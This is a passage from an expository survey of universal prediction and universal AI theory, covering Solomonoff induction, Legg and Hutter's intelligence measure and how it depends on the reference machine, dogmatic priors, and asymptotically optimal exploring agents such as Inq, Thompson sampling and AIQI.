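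If the source is random, such as a biased coin, nobody can avoid mistakes, but the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. The expected sum of the squared differences between them is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the source in bits. Solomonoff later proved that any predictor with this guarantee must be incomputable, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020). The reason, by Putnam's argument, is that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it never improves.

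A computer can still produce a series of approximations that converge to the right probabilities. Sterkenburg objects in the 2026 survey that somebody has to decide when to stop and use the current approximation. If a computable rule sets the stopping point, the result is a computable predictor, which is no longer universal. If no computable rule does, the method is still incomputable. Allowing predictors to consult an incomputable source of answers doesn't help either, because the same construction then works against the enlarged class.

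### Competing with a fixed set of experts

A computable method can instead be designed to do nearly as well as the best of a fixed list of predictors, which this literature calls experts. Suppose each expert gives a probability for the next bit and has a starting weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. After each bit, the method multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

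The usual score is log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the bit that occurs. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits if it is right. For every sequence and every expert $i$, the total losses satisfy

$$L(\text{combined}) - L(\text{expert } i) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

because the probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole sequence is at least $w_i$ times the probability that expert $i$ gives to it. With 1,024 equally weighted experts, the regret is at most 10 bits in total, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a billion, and even if an adversary chooses it.

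If the method has to guess either 0 or 1, it also needs to randomise. An adversary can make any deterministic method wrong every time. If one expert always guesses 0 and another always guesses 1, one of them must be right at least half the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the method therefore makes at least 5,000 more mistakes than the better expert, and this difference is its regret. A method that randomises with suitable weights has an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ over $T$ rounds with $N$ experts. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59 mistakes with two experts and 186 with 1,024. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the method's odds, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the next random draw.

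This approach's guarantee covers only the predictors on the list. On 101010..., a method that follows the two constant experts can have almost no regret against them and still be wrong half the time, while the alternating rule makes no mistakes. Adding the alternating rule to the list fixes that case, but the new method has its own worst case. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many more experts greatly increases computing time and can still leave infinite regret against some other predictor.

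### Rivals that somebody could actually use

Schurz restricts the comparison to methods accessible to us. A program that happens to contain next year's sports results would beat every forecaster, but nobody could write it this year except by luck, so it is hardly a fair standard. The idea resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction works if any method does.

Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into mathematics by measuring how long a pointer somebody needs to reach a piece of information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with internet access needs only a short command to download it, and a person who has memorised the play needs only the title. What is accessible therefore depends on what one already has. They call this the learner's information vantage point and represent it by a string $q$, which their version of Solomonoff induction, $M^q$, can consult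 freely. For any rival predictor with code $p$ and any data $x$, they prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + c$$

where $L$ is total log loss and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The term $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in $q$. More precisely, it is how many bits shorter an ideal description of $x$ becomes for somebody who has $q$ and then also gets $p$.

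The proof uses the fact that anyone with the rival's code can predict about as well as the rival. If the rival does much better than $M^q$, its code must therefore make the data much easier to describe. Suppose the data are 20 fair coin tosses. If the rival's program lists the results in advance, its advantage can be about 20 bits. If the program instead contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, its advantage is at most a constant, whereas an earlier bound based on the length of the rival's code would have allowed a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even by randomising, so a programmer can't expect to gain a large advantage by cleverness alone.

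The theorem also clarifies what a sequence that defeats $M^q$ must be like. If $M^q$ never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so their ideal description given $q$ is at least $n$ bits long. To the learner, the sequence looks as random as a series of coin tosses. A rival that predicts it perfectly must already contain about one bit of information for every bit it predicts.

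The bound limits how much better accessible rivals can do than $M^q$, but it doesn't guarantee that $M^q$ will predict well. It also applies only if computing time is unlimited. A program that approximates $M^q$ still has a computable worst-case sequence, on which a rival that makes the opposite predictions can beat it by an unlimited amount without running much longer.

### Doubts about the reference machine

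In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In a language like Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But on some "gruesome" reference machines the second program is shorter, and Solomonoff induction may expect the next bit to be 1. If the difference is 10 bits on each machine and no other programs matter, the Python-like machine gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0, and the gruesome machine gives the same odds that it is 1.

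Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because predictors based on different machines almost surely converge. To the objection that the method is incomputable, they reply that it has computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies conflict, since computable approximations don't always converge. A defender who uses an approximation must accept that its predictions may always depend on an arbitrary choice of machine, while the exact predictors, which do converge, can't be used by anyone.

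Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are exceptional sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works, because its reliability comes from giving some positive weight to every computable source, and many other weightings do that too. If an incomputable predictor is acceptable, a direct mixture of all computable probability distributions is also reliable and is easier to interpret.

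Ebtekar and colleagues answer the objection about machines by including every available programming language in $q$. A learner who has Python can then refer to it with a short pointer, even on a gruesome machine, so the choice of machine adds a fixed number of bits to the total loss. This is a good answer for a long sequence, where a loss of 50 bits hardly matters, but it is less convincing after ten zeros, when 50 bits are more than enough to determine the prediction. They note that one can choose the machine so that all the constants are small, but Neth is asking them to justify that choice.

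## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a single scale for every possible agent. The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for this scale than it is for prediction. An odd choice adds a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, which enough data will outweigh. An agent has no guarantee that more data will do the same, because its own actions determine which data it receives.

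### The definition and its parts

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

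Goals enter the formula as rewards because many agents can't understand instructions, while a number that measures how well things are going works for both a dog and a chess program. The environments have to be computable so that a computer can run the test. The limit on total reward replaces the usual discount factor because a fixed factor imposes a planning horizon, about 20 steps for a factor of 0.95, and for any horizon some task needs a longer one. The sum includes only environments that respond to the agent's actions, though a later variant adds environments that simulate the agent.

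The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ express Occam's razor, and *Universal Intelligence* defends them with an example. A questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Players who answer yes get the note. By the 13th note any intelligent player will say yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a definition that still favours the intelligent player, so it has to reward choices that are likely to succeed on average, even if they sometimes lead to disaster. The game with the gun counts towards the score, but if the extra rule makes its program ten bits longer than the harmless game's, it gets only 1/1,024 of that game's weight.

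The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is not the same as its difficulty. For example, an environment that produces intricate observations but gives full reward whatever the agent does has a low weight, even though every agent does perfectly in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

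The definition ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is superb in one environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless elsewhere. A program that keeps a table of which action has given the most reward after each observation can exploit easy patterns in many environments, so it scores higher. Planning ahead also helps. Suppose that resting at the bottom of a playground slide at step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, while climbing gives nothing at that step but lets the agent slide down at the next for a reward of $2^{-(k+1)}$. Climbing and sliding gives over five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input.

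### Why AIXI scores highest

The whole sum can be treated as a single environment. Let $\xi$ be the mixture that picks an environment at random according to the universal prior and then runs it. A policy's expected reward in the mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the separate environments, so

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

AIXI is by definition a policy that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$. At each step it reweights the environments by how well they predicted the history so far, works out the expected future reward of every plan under the new weights, and takes the first action of the best plan. No policy can score higher on a scale that uses the same prior. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the scale from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

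Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, use AIXI as the upper limit of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They note that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but that AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment, and a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point by arguing that a passenger would be safer in a car driven by Google's self-driving system than in one driven by AIXI, because Google's system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads on Earth.

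AIXI is incomputable, so no program can match it exactly. *Universal Intelligence* left open whether a new kind of no-free-lunch theorem might also limit how close a program can come. Leike and Hutter, who use a discount instead of a limit on total reward, prove that programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A table can list AIXI's actions for every history up to some length, and the discount makes later rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table that covers 459 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be unimaginably large and nobody could compute its entries, but it is finite, so some program contains it. Legg and Hutter had already said that they don't mind if an agent gets its results from a gigantic table.

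### Estimating the score by sampling

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. Each environment was a random program in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, to which they added a ninth for randomness. Random sampling favours short programs, so they did not need to compute $K$. Because some programs never finish, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action.

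They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 turns, an agent that acted at random scored zero. An agent that tracked the average reward of each action did better, several versions of Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) did better still, and an approximation of AIXI scored highest. The AIXI approximation did comparatively worse in shorter episodes because it learns slowly.

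The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the language uses from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of reference machine, but all these machines are very similar, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point.

### A prior that forbids exploration

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any given computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever". For each $\pi$, they construct a universal prior that has this effect, which they call a dogmatic prior.

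The construction starts with an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ until the first departure from $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are 0.5 for $\nu$ and 0.05 for $\xi$, or about 0.91 and 0.09 after rescaling to sum to 1. The prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps at least a twentieth of its original weight.

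Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and is considering a different action. With probability 0.91 it is in $\nu$ and would get nothing from then on. With probability 0.09 it is in $\xi$, where it could get at most 1. Departing is therefore worth at most

$$0.91 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1 \approx 0.09$$

If the agent keeps following $\pi$, its expected future reward under both parts of the mixture is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far. As long as this value is more than 0.1, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ takes.

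Experience can't correct the mistake, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so the weights stay at 0.91 and 0.09. Only departing from $\pi$ would provide evidence, and the agent avoids that as too dangerous. It might depart if its prospects under $\pi$ fell to 0.1 or below, since it would then have little to lose.

Suppose the left lever pays 0.2 per pull on average and the right lever pays 0.9. An agent with this dogmatic prior will keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects the payments to continue. It correctly expects about 0.2 from each pull, but it never learns that the right lever pays more. In a similar example from Leike and Hutter, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to that policy and does worse than random guessing.

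The same distortion would hardly affect a predictor. If the true source has only a twentieth of its original weight, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 4.3 extra bits in total, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted. This is why the usual argument that the reference machine matters only up to a constant doesn't carry over from prediction to action.

### A prior that makes every action equal

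Another of Leike and Hutter's priors, the indifference prior, gives AIXI no reason to prefer one action over another. It requires a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards don't count. When the only actions are 0 and 1, every program on the new reference machine begins with a string of $m$ bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program.

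For a lifetime of two steps, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent plays 01, the rest of the program receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, depending on the string. If the agent plays 11, it receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. These are the same four sequences with the same weights, so the agent's choices make no difference to its expected reward. Every policy gets the highest possible score, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

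This brings back the tie from the no-free-lunch theorems, even though the prior is universal and gives environments unequal weights, because every environment has the same weight as its copies with the actions relabelled. The tie can break if the agent lives longer than the $m$ steps the machine was designed for, since its later actions reach the program unchanged.

### Rigging the agent or the test

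Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate almost any policy. For any computable policy and any margin, one can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that AIXI follows the policy for as many steps as the discount makes important.

Some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum. Programs can score arbitrarily close to the maximum or the minimum, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a program near the minimum will score almost as low. The scale itself uses an ordinary prior here, so the low score comes from the agent's prior.

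One can also keep the agent fixed and choose a scale on which it scores badly, which requires knowing only the agent's first action. Suppose AIXI first goes left. In the two-door environment where going left gives reward 0 forever and going right gives reward 1 forever, AIXI gets no reward. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that goes right scores at least 0.99.

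Finally, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost as high as any policy can. The maximum score under that prior may itself be low, so a policy that does nothing may still earn little.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on any weights, but it can't distinguish AIXI from other agents, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy $\pi$ and any rival that does better in some environment, another environment rewards $\pi$ and punishes the rival. Leike and Hutter call this a buddy environment. If $\pi$ and the rival first choose different actions at step 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, $\pi$ beats the rival there by $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

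A buddy environment needs only finite memory, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. A driving program that never releases the brake is Pareto optimal, because some environment rewards it for continuing to brake. That environment may have a tiny weight and look nothing like a road, but it is enough to prevent any other program from Pareto dominating this one.

### The search for a natural machine

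One can object that these reference machines are contrived. On an ordinary machine, an environment that punishes departures from some policy has a counterpart that rewards them, and the two programs should be about equally long, so their effects on the agent's choice roughly cancel. A dogmatic machine gives the punishing environment a very short program but has no equally short program for the rewarding one. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural, and their theorems show only that bad machines exist, not that familiar ones are bad. But it is hard to define "natural" without simply listing the machines one likes.

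Markus Müller tried to choose a reference machine based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it is given a compiler, a program that translates between them. Müller assigned a higher probability to simulations that need shorter compilers, then looked for a weighting of all machines that would stay the same as machines went on simulating one another. Such a weighting would have favoured machines that the others can simulate with short compilers, but none exists.

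A more modest idea is to pick a trusted machine and accept only machines that have short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter work out upper bounds for their own bad machines, where $U$ is the trusted machine:

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ plus a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ plus a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

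For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the bound for running $U$ on the indifferent machine is 1,000 bits, so a limit on compiler length may well exclude it. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it can run $U$ with only 4 extra bits. If the policy is as simple as "do nothing", the bound for running the dogmatic machine on $U$ also isn't much larger than for a harmless machine. The test also requires a machine we already trust, which is what the search was meant to find.

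Another option is to choose a machine that suits the real world. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the list-based language Lisp would emphasise problems about lists, and a more complex one could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Legg and Hutter similarly suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. This gives a reason for preferring some machines to others, but the score would then measure how well an agent suits our world, and somebody would have to decide what our world is like before the test begins.

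### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest a more principled constraint. They allow negative rewards and give every environment a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. They alter the reference machine so that each program begins with a keyword, POS or NEG, that says whether to reverse the rewards. An environment and its mirror image therefore have programs of the same length, and so the same weight.

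An agent that always goes left and earns 0.3 in some environment will lose 0.3 in its mirror image. These results cancel, so every agent that ignores its rewards, including one that does nothing, now scores exactly 0 on any machine of this kind. An agent that mistakes rewards for punishments, and vice versa, scores the negative of what it would otherwise get.

Symmetry also weakens the dogmatic prior. If an environment punishes the agent for not going left at the start, its mirror image has the same weight and rewards the agent for not going left. The expected punishment and reward therefore cancel before the agent has seen any rewards.

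But the scores of agents that respond to rewards can still depend heavily on the choice of machine. Suppose an environment begins with a reward of 0.01, then gives 0.99 for going left and −0.99 for going right. In its mirror image, the first reward is −0.01, and then going right gives 0.99 and going left gives −0.99. The policy "left after a positive reward, right after a negative one" averages 0.99 over the pair, while the opposite policy averages −0.99. Swapping left and right in both environments swaps these averages and keeps the symmetry. So for any deterministic agent, one can choose a pair in which it averages 0 or less while some other agent averages 0.99, then choose a symmetric machine that gives this pair nearly all of the weight.

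Alexander and Hutter also show how to construct machines on which renaming the actions doesn't change complexity. Such a machine would give the original pair and the swapped pair equal weight. But renaming the actions doesn't change an environment that rewards agents for repeating their first action, or one that rewards them for switching, so the machine could still give one of these much more weight than the other. Each symmetry removes one kind of bias but leaves the remaining weights undetermined.

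### Accepting a relative score

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Each universal prior has its own AIXI, which is the best agent by that prior's standard. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this relativity could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a reference machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

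This position is consistent, and it resembles Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view that a learning method is justified relative to a model that somebody supplies. But it makes "agent A is more intelligent than agent B" incomplete until one names the machine, and a critic who prefers another machine hasn't made a mistake. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would be useful, but people would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

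A current dispute about measuring AI systems raises a similar question, although it concerns trained language models, which Leike and Hutter's theorems don't cover. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Developers would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity is an excellent research tool but misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies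 towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it doesn't measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) offers some support for the objection that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Among models whose weights are public, a general index of ability rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did among the leading models. If this also held for the most advanced private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress, which is easier to defend than making it the only one. *Universal Intelligence* mentions a related doubt about tests based on text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction, because it isn't clear that a powerful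 compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose AI.

### Training before the test

A last reply is to give agents a training period before scoring them. Legg and Veness expect that AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine. Whether training helps an agent depends on what it does during that period.

Suppose an agent with the dogmatic prior only watches recordings of other agents pulling the right lever and earning 0.9. The threatening environment $\nu$ produces the same observations as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the dogma, so the recordings are not evidence against $\nu$. The agent may learn a lot about the others and still assign a probability of 0.91 to being punished if it copies them.

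If the trainers instead make the agent pull the right lever once, and it earns any reward, that rules out $\nu$ immediately. This is a good defence against an unplanned bias, but it fails against a prior designed with the training in mind. Such a prior can favour an environment that behaves normally until training ends and then punishes departures. Nothing that happens during training is evidence against this environment, so the agent begins the test as dogmatic as before.

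The agent would have to keep exploring after training. Leike and Hutter attribute the whole problem to a lack of exploration, because an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, while it still depends heavily on its prior. They describe BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis that continues to explore. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In an environment that really does punish departures forever, BayesExp would lose all later reward after its first such experiment, and the dogmatic agent would be right never to try it.

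## Environments with irreversible mistakes

An agent that never stops exploring can overcome the bias of almost any prior, so we could judge agents by how they do in the long run. This standard doesn't weight environments, so it doesn't depend on a reference machine. But exploring means taking actions with unknown consequences, and in some environments the effects of a single mistake are permanent.

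With the two doors, even an agent that randomises has a worst-case regret of at least half the available reward. The bound rises with the number of doors. If only one of $n$ doors is good, the agent opens some door with probability at most $1/n$. That door may be the good one, so the worst-case regret is at least $1-1/n$ of the available reward, or 99% with a hundred doors.

Theoretical work usually avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment has no traps, or by returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that neither approach suits performing surgery or controlling an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulation captures everything that matters.

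### Two long-run standards

To judge an agent partway through its life, we need its value from a given history onwards:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_t\Big]$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ on. Dividing by it keeps the discounting from shrinking all values to zero as time passes.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ shrinks to zero in every environment $\nu$ in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap vanishes on average:

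$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\big] \to 0$$

If chance plays a part, the limits must hold with probability 1.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives the same reward with probability 1/3. An agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps. It pulls the worse lever only 20 times in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is at least 0.033 below the maximum whenever it is about to pull the worse lever. It keeps returning to that lever forever, so it isn't strongly optimal.

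### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it isn't, and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. With a dogmatic prior, it stops because it expects exploration to be punished, but it can also stop simply because exploring would lose some reward.

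*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) presents a small example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting points, with less weight the later they are.

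With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, so another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from the safe action. The agent therefore makes a last try at some point. If the risky action starts paying after that, the agent will go on earning 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, and it fails both standards.

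Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong. As an exception, they mention that a Bayesian agent is strongly optimal if the environment has a fixed set of states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and it plans further and further ahead over time.

### What deterministic agents can't do

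Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, at least if the discount is computable. Suppose "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each "down" lowers the agent's value by 0.05, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing it. A second environment is identical until then, but the next "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never plays "down" again in this environment either, so it never gets this reward. Its value remains 1/2, while playing "down" once would be worth 0.9. For other discounts, the proof uses a longer run of "down" to unlock the reward.

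If the policy is also computable, it can't even be weakly optimal. The diagonal construction gives an environment where the reward is 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 whenever it follows the policy, so the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is always 1.

A discount that makes the agent plan too far ahead also rules out weak optimality. With the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, about half of the remaining weight at step $t$ falls between steps $t$ and $2t$, so the agent plans over roughly the next thousand steps at step 1,000 and the next million at step 1,000,000. Finding a large reward may then require an experiment that lasts as many steps as the agent has already taken. Continuing to run such experiments takes up a fixed share of the agent's time, which is too much for weak optimality, but an agent that stops running them may miss the reward.

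With an ordinary discount factor such as 0.9, however, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It goes through a list of these environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, it also has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of random actions about $\log n$ steps long. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

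The agent can change its guess about the environment only a finite number of times, because it never moves past the true environment on the list. If it settled on a wrong guess that led to bad decisions, then in some later burst it would happen to take the right actions for long enough to expose the error. The agent is incomputable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

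### Exploration that fades but never ends

The proof against strong optimality assumes that the agent either stops exploring or keeps losing a noticeable amount of reward by exploring. A randomised agent can do neither. If it plays "down" with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the expected loss at each step shrinks to zero, but the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so it keeps trying "down" forever. Between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, it will try "down" about seven times on average.

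*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this freedom to construct an agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. The theorem is consistent with the 2011 result, which covers only deterministic policies. But it makes a 2015 list by Leike and Hutter out of date, because that list marked strong optimality as impossible.

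Exploring at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would not be enough. If "down" reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of useful tries is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, so the agent may never make one. Inq instead considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and estimates how much each would change its beliefs about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it, and it decides again at each step whether to continue.

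Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring shrinks to zero. Once that probability is small, even the most informative expeditions would yield little new information. Inq's predictions for every plan of a given length are therefore nearly correct, and the plan it rates best is nearly optimal. This requires a bounded planning horizon, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible without one. Inq is also incomputable, and they note that no computable agent can be strongly optimal in this class of environments, even with randomisation.

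BayesExp is similar but explores in bursts, whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It is only weakly optimal, because its value drops during each burst.

In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment until most of the discount's weight has passed, and then draws again. It explores only as a side effect of these random draws. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the method's expected gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero, though occasional large gaps can still occur at unpredictable times.

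Leike explains the result by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. Environments in the first group have an optimal policy that also works well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Those in the second overestimate the available reward, and the agent discovers this when it acts on them. Those in the third underestimate it, but the agent comes to consider them less likely when it draws an environment from the first group and earns more than they predicted.

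For all these agents, the prior affects how long learning takes but not its eventual result, so the choice of reference machine stops mattering, though only in the limit. None of the theorems gives a bound on how long the agent needs, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 cares mainly about the next few hundred steps, but a bad prior could mislead it for a trillion.

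### A universal agent without a model of its environment

Every agent described so far uses explicit models of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, construct an agent called AIQI that doesn't. It predicts how much reward it will earn over the next $H$ steps after each possible action, using a weighted mixture of predictors that it updates on experience. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

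They prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can set up AIQI so that its gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI meets a tolerance of 0.1 if it acts at random on one step in 1,000, predicts rewards 66 steps ahead and rounds its predictions down to one of 1,000 levels. The tolerance can't be zero because AIQI keeps acting at random at the same rate.

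The guarantee depends on a grain-of-truth condition, which broadly means that the truth must have positive weight in the agent's prior. For Inq, the truth is the environment, and a universal prior gives every computable environment positive weight. The condition is stronger for AIQI, because its mixture must contain the correct predictor of the agent's own rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's future actions, which in turn depend on the mixture.

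Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. The mixture contains the correct predictor if it includes every predictor that a program with this oracle can compute, and if such a program can also simulate the environment. Agents that learn about equally powerful agents face a similar problem of self-reference.

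AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. If it watches a clumsy driver for long enough, it may learn which action is best when followed by clumsy driving, which isn't always the best action for a good driver. AIXI learns to act optimally whenever any policy can, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where some policy could succeed from the same observations.

### Meeting every danger

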